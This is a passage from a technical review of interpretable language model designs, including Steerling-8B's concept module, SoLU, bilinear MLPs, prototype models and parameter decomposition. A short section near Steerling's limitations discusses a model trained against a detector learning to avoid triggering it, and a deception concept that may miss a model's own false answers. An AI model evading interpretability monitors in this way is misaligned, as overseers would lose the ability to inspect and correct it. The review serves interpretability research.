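Madsen and colleagues stress that this decomposition involves no approximation. This is true because the residual is defined as *h* minus the other two parts. Adding the three parts together would return *h* even if the concept vectors were random, so exactness alone guarantees little. When nobody is steering, the unembedding receives the same vector it would have received without the concept module.

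The decomposition is informative only if the residual is small and each vector represents the concept in its label. Several parts of the training are meant to ensure both.

The concept loss compares predictions with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the software first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens. If the activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

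A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave over, which shrinks the residual. Training also drops the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model relies on it less. An independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating the known part, by penalising the two for varying together from token to token. (An earlier concept bottleneck for generative models used an orthogonality loss for this, which pushes the two sets of vectors towards right angles.)

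To limit leakage, training replaces the predicted concept values with the labelled ones, every time at the start and half the time later on. When the share of replaced values fell to zero in a smaller test model, the model's capabilities didn't suffer, but its concept vectors matched their labels much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. The share still falls to zero in Steerling's second training phase, which covers the last 150 billion of its 1.35 trillion tokens, because no labels are available when people use the model.

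The researchers also tried removing the residual altogether from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, levelled off at around 31% instead of 36%, and its loss was much worse, so they kept the residual.

### How much the named concepts carry

The metric called concept contribution measures how much of a logit comes from the concept module instead of the residual:

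(|known| + |unknown|) ÷ (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

| Metric | After pretraining | After second phase | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Match between concept vectors and labels (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

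The figure of almost 90% includes the unknown concepts. In the example above, the score for "goal" would be 3.5 ÷ 3.8, or 92%, although the two named concepts supply only 61%. Madsen and colleagues don't report how Steerling's score divides between known and unknown concepts. Someone would have to interpret the unknown concepts after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

According to *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs' February 2026 announcement of the model, removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the model can largely do without the residual, but the unknown concepts were still in place. Removing those as well would show how well the model performs with the named concepts alone.

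The metric also measures the size of logits rather than their effect on which token is chosen. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. In the example, the unknown concepts add 1.2 to one word's logit and 1.0 to the other's, so only the 0.2 difference affects which word is more likely. A measure based on such differences would be more informative.

The concept loss is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the researchers' test on new text, Atlas assigned about 8 of the 33,732 labels to each chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.002. The 96.2% AUC reported in the announcement for detecting known concepts is better evidence. AUC is the chance that Steerling ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

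For the last metric in the table, Mistral Small rates how well a concept's name fits the tokens that the concept's vector raises most. No loss in the first phase trained this match directly, so the score of 3.73 is evidence that the vectors tend to raise relevant words. The independence loss rose after instruction tuning, which means that the known and unknown parts overlapped more, and the researchers aren't sure why.

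### What the module costs

The report's main claim is that the penalty for making a model readable doesn't grow with the model's size. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models at several sizes, each with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module shifts the scaling curves by a small, fixed amount.

In the fitted curves, the loss of ordinary next-token models scales as compute to the power −0.060, or −0.070 with the concept module. For diffusion models, the exponent is −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. If these curves held at larger scales, the models with the module would eventually reach a lower loss than those without it. The researchers don't claim this, because the small models distort the fit. The concept list is the same size for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest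 model but only 4% in Steerling. The module therefore puts small models at an unusually large disadvantage, which shrinks as model size increases and makes the fitted curves steeper.

This makes a growing penalty look unlikely within the range tested, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is for big models. The researchers describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the training budgets they list for the comparison run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², and they report no version of it without the module. They predicted its loss fairly well from the small models, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72, so nothing went badly wrong at the larger size.

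All four interpretability metrics also improved with compute in both types of model. The forecasts for Steerling were close for three of them. For the independence loss, a forecast based on compute alone was 2.16, and one based on model size and training text was 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, which is better than the first forecast but worse than the second.

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8%, so Steerling is about 11% lower in relative terms. It beats the two weakest, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but is far behind the strongest, OLMo 2 7B, which averages 67.3%. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averages 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models average 45.4%.

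These gaps can't be attributed to the concept module alone, because Steerling also had less compute and its training text contained little mathematics or code. The first phase also hid too many tokens near its end, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a quarter from its best. The second phase more than made up for that loss. The results show that a model with a concept module can reach the level of older open models, all of which are well below today's frontier.

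### Steering as a test of the labels

If a concept's label correctly describes its vector, adding the vector to the hidden states should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts, adding the vector at a chosen layer and every layer after it. Mistral Small then rated how clearly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2.

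| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither steering nor prompting, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Label and description in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after second phase | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering after pretraining brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but clearly reduced output quality. For about a third of the concepts, steering did not activate the concept at any strength. The researchers attribute this to the model never having encountered such an intervention during training. Evidently, the backbone's earlier layers also cannot always represent a concept using the vector that expresses it at the output.

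The team then trained the model to respond to steering. In four short stretches of the second phase, they added concept vectors to the hidden states and used two further losses. One trained the model to activate the matching concept, and the other to give high probability to words with a high lift for that concept. Steering improved, though its overall score only reached about the level prompting had achieved before. Successful steering after this training is weaker evidence of what a concept meant to the model beforehand, because the model was trained to produce that response.

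In its announcement, Guide Labs presents steering as a possible substitute for thousands of safety training examples. The benchmark measures whether text is about a chosen concept, not whether the model behaves safely, so it doesn't test this claim.

### What happens before the sum

The most serious limitation is that the sum begins at the last hidden state. By then, 32 layers of attention and MLPs have already computed *h*, which determines the logits. The concept module breaks *h* into parts but doesn't show how the layers computed it. The module might list the same concepts whether the model added two numbers correctly, recalled a memorised answer or followed a hidden instruction.

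Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this. They define inherent interpretability as a guarantee for specific questions about an output, and say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

Steerling has two other ways of tracing an output. One measures how much each word in the prompt influenced it. The software gradually changes each word's embedding from the mask to the actual word and adds up the effect on the logit along the way. The mask is a better starting point than the zeros other methods often use, because it appears in the model's training. The blends in between never occur in training, however, and the scores show which words had an influence but not how the layers processed them.

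The link to training data is looser. The software searches for training chunks that resemble the output, and the report says plainly that this shows similarity and not causation. (Some other designs predict from prototypes, learned vectors that each stand for a group of similar training examples.)

A short forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the separate objection that training on concept labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post connects this to a familiar AI safety warning against training a model on the output of the tool meant to inspect it.

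The objection fails for the last step, because the contributions are part of the logit and subtracting one changes the prediction by a known amount. The concept loss also creates no obvious pressure towards concealment, since it rewards recognising a topic and doesn't penalise any particular representation. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because training could produce a module that labels topics well while the layers before it determine the words by other means, with much of their influence passing through the unknown concepts.

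Leakage also remains an open problem. Madsen and colleagues distinguish between knowing how a concept's value affects the output and knowing everything the value represents, and they class leakage as a failure of the second. Replacing predicted values with labelled ones should reduce leakage, but none of the four metrics measures it. The independence loss checks only for linear overlap between the known and unknown parts, so it wouldn't detect gender hidden in the value for "sports". Researchers could test for this directly by trying to predict gender from the "sports" value across texts with the same sports label.

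Guide Labs has published the model's weights, so outsiders can run such tests. The results given here come from the company itself, which trained the models and designed most of the metrics.

For alignment, the choice of concepts matters as much as the architecture. Only 8 of the 33,732 labels concern alignment, and all the labels describe what a piece of text contains. A deception concept learned from such labels should respond to a story about a con man, but there is no particular reason to expect it to respond when the model itself gives a false answer in neutral language.

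Madsen and colleagues hope later training can reward a model for the concepts it uses to reach a decision, as well as for what it writes. The forum post's objection would then apply more strongly, because a model trained against a detector may learn to avoid triggering it without changing what it does.

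## Transformers with changed components

Steerling-8B shows which concepts feed the last step of a prediction, but its earlier layers are as hard to read as any other transformer's. Several groups have instead tried to replace one component that is hard to interpret, such as the MLP or attention, with one that people can read, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

### SoLU: neurons that compete

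In a standard MLP, the nonlinear function treats each neuron separately, so it does little to stop the model from spreading a feature over many neurons. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes neurons compete:

SoLU(*u*) = *u* × softmax(*u*)

Here *u* is the list of inputs to the neurons. The softmax takes the exponential of each entry and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the largest entries get most of the weight. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 95% of its length, while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and keeps only a quarter. A feature therefore keeps nearly all of its strength only if it is represented by one neuron or very few.

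Some of the researchers tested whether this helped by looking at the texts that activated a neuron most, without knowing which model it came from. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%. They examined only 60 neurons per model, so the gap at 50 billion parameters is about five neurons and could be due to chance.

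With SoLU alone, models also performed only as well as ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this with an extra layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's average from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector to a tenth of its size, the normalisation scales it back up. The model can then use features spread over many neurons again, as long as no strong single-neuron feature is active at the same time.

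The researchers found signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand of its activations by hand and found that many more of the weak ones were unrelated to those words after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. Someone who looks only at the SoLU activations would miss the features that return this way.

Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure too, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. The 60% figure also describes only which texts activate a neuron, not what the neuron does. They have firmer causal evidence from a one-layer model, where each neuron acts directly on the logits. One neuron in that model responds to data encoded as random-looking letters and raises the probability of more such letters. SoLU does not make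 attention easier to interpret.

### Bilinear layers: reading the weights

Even if a neuron has a clear meaning, it may be unclear how the layer computes the neuron's value. Many recent MLPs multiply the input by two matrices, apply a nonlinear function to one of the results, and multiply the two results entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function, so each neuron computes the product of two weighted sums, (*w* · *x*)(*v* · *x*). Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that this would make bilinear layers easier to interpret, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gave an early demonstration.

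Take a neuron with the weights *w* = (1, 1) and *v* = (1, −1). It computes

(*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = *x*₁² − *x*₂².

The cross terms cancel, so the matrix of this expression has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only stretches or flips, lie along the two axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The neuron's output therefore rises with the size of *x*₁ and falls with the size of *x*₂, whatever their signs. This is not obvious from the weights, which form a sum and a difference.

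The same works for a whole layer. Choose an output direction, add up the matrices of all the neurons according to how much they contribute to it, and find the eigenvectors *eᵢ* and eigenvalues *λᵢ* of the symmetric part of the result. The layer's output in that direction is exactly

Σ *λᵢ*(*eᵢ* · *x*)².

Obtaining this formula doesn't require running the model, and each term depends on only one eigenvector. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few directions account for most of what the layer does.

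Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found this in small models that recognise handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the top stroke and the next two detect the bottom part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely changed accuracy. They also used the eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to an image, made the model misread it as a chosen digit. The patterns worked much better than shuffled versions, so these eigenvectors affect the classification.

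In a language model, the output directions of a middle layer have no obvious meaning, so Pearce and colleagues took both input and output features from sparse autoencoders. They describe one circuit, which they say they cherry-picked, in a six-layer model trained on stories. Features for negative words such as "bad" and features for negations such as "not" have little effect separately, but together they activate a feature that makes positive words such as "good" more likely.

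Two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66 explain much of this. In idealised form, the sentiment *s* contributes equally to both, while the negation *n* adds to one and subtracts from the other. The output is then proportional to (*s* + *n*)² − (*s* − *n*)² = 4*sn*, which is zero unless both are present. The two eigenvectors' combined output correlated with the feature's actual activation at 0.66. This is good evidence about how the layer computes the feature, but Pearce and colleagues don't report removing the circuit to see whether the text changes.

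In models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only the inputs that activate the feature. The correlations depend heavily on the autoencoder, however. When the researchers trained one 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The formula is exact, but it describes one feature in terms of others that a second network has to find. The models also still use ordinary attention.

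The change has little effect on performance. To reach the same loss as a model with SwiGLU, the usual choice in current models, a small bilinear model needed about 6% more training data but no more training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than a control model's.

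### The ParityTransformer: a dictionary computed from numbers

Another option is to build something like an autoencoder into the model, so that the features are part of the model's computation. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a bottleneck in front of every MLP. The bottleneck selects a few features from a large dictionary, and the MLP receives only the vector rebuilt from them.

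A learned dictionary at every layer would take up a lot of memory. It would increase a model of 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 or 14.2 billion, depending on the size of the dictionary. The ParityTransformer instead computes each feature's direction from the feature's number:

1. Write the number in binary. Feature 5 is 101.
2. For each coordinate of the direction, look up in a fixed table which of these bits to use.
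3. Count the ones among them. An even number of ones gives a plus sign and an odd number a minus sign.
4. Divide by the square root of the number of coordinates, so that the direction has length 1.

For example, suppose there are four coordinates, which use bit 1, bit 2, bits 1 and 3, and bits 2 and 3. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so its counts are 1, 0, 2 and 1, and its direction is (−½, ½, ½, −½). Feature 6 is 110, so its counts are all 1, and its direction is (−½, −½, −½, −½). The dot product of the two directions is zero, so they don't interfere.

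The real table uses a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes, which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to the researchers. With 1,024 coordinates, the construction guarantees that the dot product of any two directions is at most about 0.06 in size. The first 1,024 features each use a single coordinate instead of the hash.

The bottleneck chooses the active features by comparing the input with a first group of directions, keeping the best matches, and then checking only their "children". A child's number differs from its parent's in a fixed set of bits, so its direction is the parent's with a fixed pattern of signs flipped. This lets one matrix multiplication score all of a feature's children.

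None of these directions are learned. Mack and colleagues assume that almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because training can adapt the rest of the network until each direction means something.

This makes training much less efficient. With 1.3 billion parameters, the ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.81, about 6.7 times the 3 billion that a dense model needed to reach 2.83. At about 200 million parameters, the ratio was 9.4. Each token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process, and Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as long overall as it does for a dense model. They report no dense model trained on the full 20 billion tokens, so it is unknown how much worse the ParityTransformer's loss is when both models train on the same amount of data. The 1.3-billion-parameter dense model was also trained on little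 more than two tokens per parameter, which is very little, and the ratio might differ for models capable enough to be useful.

On a standard benchmark for autoencoders, a small classifier detected known properties slightly better from the built-in features (0.80) than from the features of two kinds of autoencoder trained on the dense model (0.79 and 0.77). The built-in features also showed almost no absorption of general features by specific ones. But they scored lower when a language model tried to describe them (0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89).

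Mack and colleagues point out that such ratings are weak evidence, since autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights score nearly as well. Their better evidence comes from editing features at one MLP layer to change the model's answers in three well-studied tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun. The edits show that some of the built-in features cause behaviour, and fewer were needed than with autoencoder features.

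The bottleneck prevents the MLP from using anything outside the list of active features, but it doesn't guarantee that each feature has one meaning or show what the MLP does with the features. Attention still reads the residual stream directly. Adding a bottleneck in front of attention as well gave a similar loss but made the features harder to interpret.

### The Prototype Transformer: replacing attention

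*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi et al., ICML 2026) replaces attention with learned vectors called prototypes. Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype has its own channel for passing information between tokens.

- Write: the layer compares each token's vector with all the prototypes and uses a softmax to divide the token's information among the 32 channels.
- Store: each channel keeps a weighted average of what earlier tokens wrote to it. At every step, the weight of older tokens shrinks by a learned factor β. With β = 0.9, a token's weight halves about every 6.6 steps.
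- Read: the layer compares the current token with the prototypes again, after multiplying it by another matrix, and adds up the channels in proportion to the match.

Updating a running average takes little computation, so the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with its square as in attention. However, each channel stores only one average, so two unrelated kinds of information blur together if they share a channel. This encourages prototypes to specialise but makes it harder to recover a particular earlier token.

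The researchers trained a 12-layer version and three other models on a 250-million-token sample of web text. Mamba and DeltaNet are other designs whose computation grows linearly with sequence length. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE average | Elo rating of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
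| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1042 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

The Elo ratings come from a language model that judged pairs of texts. A lead of 46 points over the LLaMA-style model means winning about 57% of comparisons, which is weak evidence compared with the clear gap in perplexity. The design also made poor use of long texts. When the researchers lengthened the context of a smaller version from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while the ordinary transformer's fell slightly. Doubling the width of the vectors mostly solved this.

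To test whether prototypes stand for nameable concepts, Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten texts that most strongly activated each one and had it rate from 1 to 10 how clearly the main theme stood apart from others. Prototypes averaged 6.5, autoencoder features from the LLaMA-style model 5.5 to 5.9, its attention heads 5.0 and a random baseline 3.2. However, GPT-5.1 also counted almost four unrelated themes per prototype, which means many prototypes have no single name.

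The researchers also tested what the prototypes do. Blocking one associated with women lowered the probability of the word "women" by 3.1% on average and by 16.6% in the most affected sentence. Disrupting a male prototype raised that probability by up to 17%, and disrupting a neutral one had almost no effect. The average drop was 10% for "New Zealand" but below 1% for "mental". Perplexity on other text mostly changed by less than 1%. These prototypes therefore have specific effects, but the model evidently has other ways to predict the same words. The averages may somewhat overstate the effects, because the researchers used the largest drop wherever they tried several prototypes or training runs.

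A prototype's name describes which tokens write to its channel, but the channel's content is still an ordinary vector that nobody has decoded, and the MLPs are standard. One robustness test suggests that the model's predictions depend a lot on these parts. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in details such as typos or synonyms, and copied the prototype weights from one sentence to the other. The predictions for the two sentences moved closer together in only about half of the cases.

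### PRISM: from a prediction to its training examples

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use prototypes at the output instead. Their design, PRISM, comes from Harvard and Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B. It also makes each logit a sum of contributions, here from prototypes and a residual. A prototype's activation measures how closely the last hidden state aligns with the prototype's direction, and only the few most strongly activated prototypes contribute.

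The main difference from Steerling is that nobody chooses the concepts beforehand. One additional loss pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in the current batch of training text, and another pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. Each prototype then represents a cluster of similar places in the training data.

In one example, a children's story says that a broken thing can be fixed "with a little ...". One prototype supports "bit", as in "a little bit", and another supports "love", "care" and "effort". The software can retrieve the training passages closest to each prototype.

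In tests on children's stories, the clustering losses raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. When Ley and colleagues attached prototypes to an already trained dense model, the similarity reached only 0.47, so this structure has to develop during training. The model's predictions depend mostly on the prototypes. Removing them increased the loss by about 8.1, while removing the residual increased it by 0.64, which still raises the perplexity from 3.5 to 6.6.

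As with the training chunks that Steerling retrieves, resemblance doesn't show influence. To estimate influence, researchers usually compute

influence = *g*ₜₑₛₜᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ.

Each *g* is a gradient, which describes how the loss changes with the model's parameters. One is for the test text and the other is for the training example. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the loss. In a large model, *H* is too big to invert exactly, and small errors in approximating it can cause large errors in the result.

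PRISM does the calculation only for the prototypes, so it leaves out any effect a training example had on the rest of the network. Clustering makes the prototypes nearly independent in this calculation, which makes it much more stable and, according to Ley and colleagues, about 500 times faster than standard methods that use the same memory.

That is also where PRISM is least readable, because every layer before the output is a normal transformer layer. A prototype's effect on the logits can be calculated exactly. Ley and colleagues report that suppressing chosen prototypes removed unwanted behaviour without making the text measurably worse. In models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tasks was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable dense models.

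### What readability costs at scale

These designs seem to lose less performance or need less extra training compute when information can bypass the readable part. SoLU lost no performance at 50 billion parameters once an extra layer normalisation let suppressed features back in, and PRISM's penalty is small partly because it leaves the layers and a residual untouched. Without the extra normalisation, SoLU cut the model's effective size by a third or more. The ParityTransformer, whose MLPs receive only the listed features, takes about ten times as much compute to train as an ordinary transformer. OpenAI's weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary transformer, but they make more of the computation readable. Bilinear layers have a small penalty for a different reason, because they make the computation easier to follow but leave the features to be found by other means.

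Limited evidence suggests that the penalty doesn't grow with model size. The ParityTransformer's need for extra data fell from 9.4 times at its smaller size to 6.7 times at its larger one. The Prototype Transformer's perplexity was 15.0% above the ordinary transformer's in the small setting and 14.3% above it in the large one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and these figures don't show whether the larger models are equally readable.

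Only the SoLU experiments measured readability over a wide range of model sizes, and the benefit shrank from about 25 percentage points to 9 in the largest model. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in bigger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in a minute or two. If so, the other designs could have the same problem. None of them has readability results for a model above 1.6 billion parameters.

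## Splitting a trained network's weights into simple parts

Most of the designs described so far require training a new model, which would be very expensive at frontier scale. Some researchers therefore try to rewrite a trained model as readable parts, either by training substitutes for its layers or by splitting its own weights.

### Substitutes for the MLP layers

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the MLP's output *y* from the MLP's input *x* instead of rebuilding the vector it receives:

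*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*), *ŷ* = *Dz*

*E* and *D* are learned matrices, and *f* sets small values to zero, so only a few features in the long list *z* are active. Training minimises

‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ Σ *zᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖,

where *dᵢ* is the direction that feature *i* writes.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such substitutes to draw attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt. The nodes are the tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens, and each edge gives one node's contribution to another. The substitutes were cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to the outputs of several MLPs. The researchers fixed the attention weights at their values on that prompt.

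A transcoder never matches its MLP exactly, so the graph includes an error term *e* = *y* − *ŷ* at every layer, where *y* is the MLP's output and *ŷ* is the transcoder's. In an invented example, if the MLP outputs (3.0, 1.0) and the transcoder outputs (2.4, 1.2), the error is (0.6, −0.2). Adding the error back makes the total exact by definition, as with Steerling's residual. The error measures how much the features missed but doesn't identify what they missed. Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also doesn't explain why each head attended where it did.

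To check a graph's faithfulness, researchers calculate how much of the influence on the answer runs through features instead of error terms. They also change a feature in the original model and see whether later activations change as the graph predicts. The hardest check is to drop the error terms and run the substitute alone. For the 18-layer model mentioned in the first section, the substitute's most probable token then matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

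*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not which function connects them. This means you can't compute a model's answer from the graph.

Goodfire, the company behind much of the work on splitting weights, makes the more basic objection that these methods learn from a layer's inputs and outputs and treat its weights as a black box. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of the danger, in which someone invents a separate component for every training text, active only on that text and built to give the right output. Together, these components would match the model perfectly on the training data, but someone could build them without ever looking inside the model.

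### A matrix as a sum of parts

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is a column times a row, *uv*ᵀ. It maps an input *x* to (*v* · *x*)*u*, so its output depends only on the component of *x* along *v* and always lies along *u*.

Take the matrix diag(2, 3), which doubles the first entry of a vector and triples the second:

diag(2, 3) = [2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3]

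(The semicolons separate rows.) For the input (1, 0), the first part outputs (2, 0) and the second outputs (0, 0), so scaling down or removing the second part doesn't change the answer. The input (1, 1) requires both parts.

There are other ways to split the matrix, such as

diag(2, 3) = [1 1; 1.5 1.5] + [1 −1; −1.5 1.5].

These parts also have rank one, but the input (1, 0) now needs both, because their outputs, (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), have to cancel in the second entry. The first split needs fewer parts per input if most inputs have only one nonzero entry, while the second needs fewer if most inputs are multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The weights alone don't determine the best split, so the method also needs data.

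A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. For example, a matrix that turns music, French and code into the three arrows from the first section has two rows, but it naturally splits into three parts, one for each arrow. The method can therefore separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

### What training requires of the parts

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each component had a value for every weight in the model, so a hundred components took as much memory as a hundred copies of the model. The method used attributions to estimate which components mattered for each input. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) switched to rank-one components, trained a second network to predict which ones matter, and tested those predictions by removing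 components at random. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 version, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals.

In VPD, each weight matrix is

*W* = Σ *u_c v_c*ᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the parts fail to cover. For every part at every token, the second network predicts an importance *g_c* between 0 and 1. The software then multiplies the part by a mask

*m_c* = *g_c* + (1 − *g_c*)*r_c*, with *r_c* between 0 and 1.

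A part with importance 1 always runs in full. A part with importance 0 can run at any strength, depending on *r_c*, and so can Δ. If *W′* stands for the masked weights, training minimises a weighted sum of these losses:

- Output: *D*(*f*(*x* | *W*), *f*(*x* | *W′*)), the divergence between the original predictions and those made with the masked weights. It is zero if they agree. VPD computes it once with random values of *r* and once with adversarial ones.
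- Number of parts: Σ *g_c*ᵖ, averaged over tokens, which pushes importances towards zero.
- Frequency: Σ *g_c*ᵖ log₂(1 + *n_c*), where *n_c* is the sum of *g_c*ᵖ over all tokens in the batch.
- Leftover: the average squared entry of Δ, which pushes the parts to sum to the original weights.

Two unrelated parts can sometimes merge into a single rank-one matrix, and the frequency loss discourages this. A merged part that is fully important on 100 tokens adds 100 × log₂ 101, or about 666, to the loss. Two separate parts that are each fully important on 50 tokens add about 567 in total, so the loss pushes training toward keeping them apart.

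Adding two more parts to diag(2, 3), *C* = [0 0; 4 0] and −*C*, shows why the masks vary. All four parts still sum to the original matrix. On the input (1, 0), removing both *C* and −*C* changes nothing, so a method that only removed unimportant parts together would classify both as unimportant. But with *C* at half strength and −*C* at full strength, the output is (2, −2) instead of (2, 0). Random masks quickly reveal this problem. In a model with thousands of parts, however, the damaging combinations may be too rare to find by chance, so the adversary repeatedly adjusts *r* to increase the divergence.

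### From toy networks to a small language model

The first tests used toy networks whose mechanisms researchers already knew. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition can recover such mechanisms even when they are in superposition, have several dimensions, or don't correspond to single neurons, heads or layers. The stochastic version did this better than the attribution-based version, and avoided the earlier method's tendency to shrink the weights. Later work with the stochastic version found the induction heads in a toy transformer. These results show that the method can find separate mechanisms where they exist, but not that a real language model consists of them.

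The main test of VPD used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. Only about 10,000 of these were ever used to any meaningful extent, and an average token needed 205 of them.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of original training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
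| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the parts almost reproduce the model, but the few that supposedly matter on each token perform like a model with much less training. (A 16-million-feature autoencoder did about as badly, at 10%, when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4.) The adversary does more damage. The average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, so the "unimportant" parts could destroy the output.

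The network that predicts importance is also hard to interpret. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that its layers contain about 400 million weights, six times as many as the whole model it helps to explain.

The same method also works on attention, which is a clear advantage over transcoders. In one layer, a query part and a key part, each active on more than 96% of tokens, together direct attention to the most recent tokens. Their weights span several heads, and removing their joint contribution eliminated this attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. Studying one head at a time would therefore have split up a single mechanism.

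The number of parts in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available ranged from half to four times the baseline. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, as broad features split into narrower ones.

### Six parts or 150

The explanation depends heavily on how strict the test is. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the parts behind this prediction by switching the others off. With only six parts left on, the probability rose to 0.895. Four of the six carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

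They then let an adversary set the strengths of all the other parts, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When the search included the adversary from the start, it kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Many of the extra parts presumably suppress other words. The six parts do lead to the answer, but an account based on them alone would leave out most of the computation.

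The replication of OpenAI's sparse transformers found the same problem with pruning. Here it appears in a dense model, and training had already fixed the parts, so choosing which ones to keep was enough to produce a misleading explanation. Even the larger account is unfinished, since Bushnaq and colleagues traced only its strongest pathways and don't claim to understand all 150 parts.

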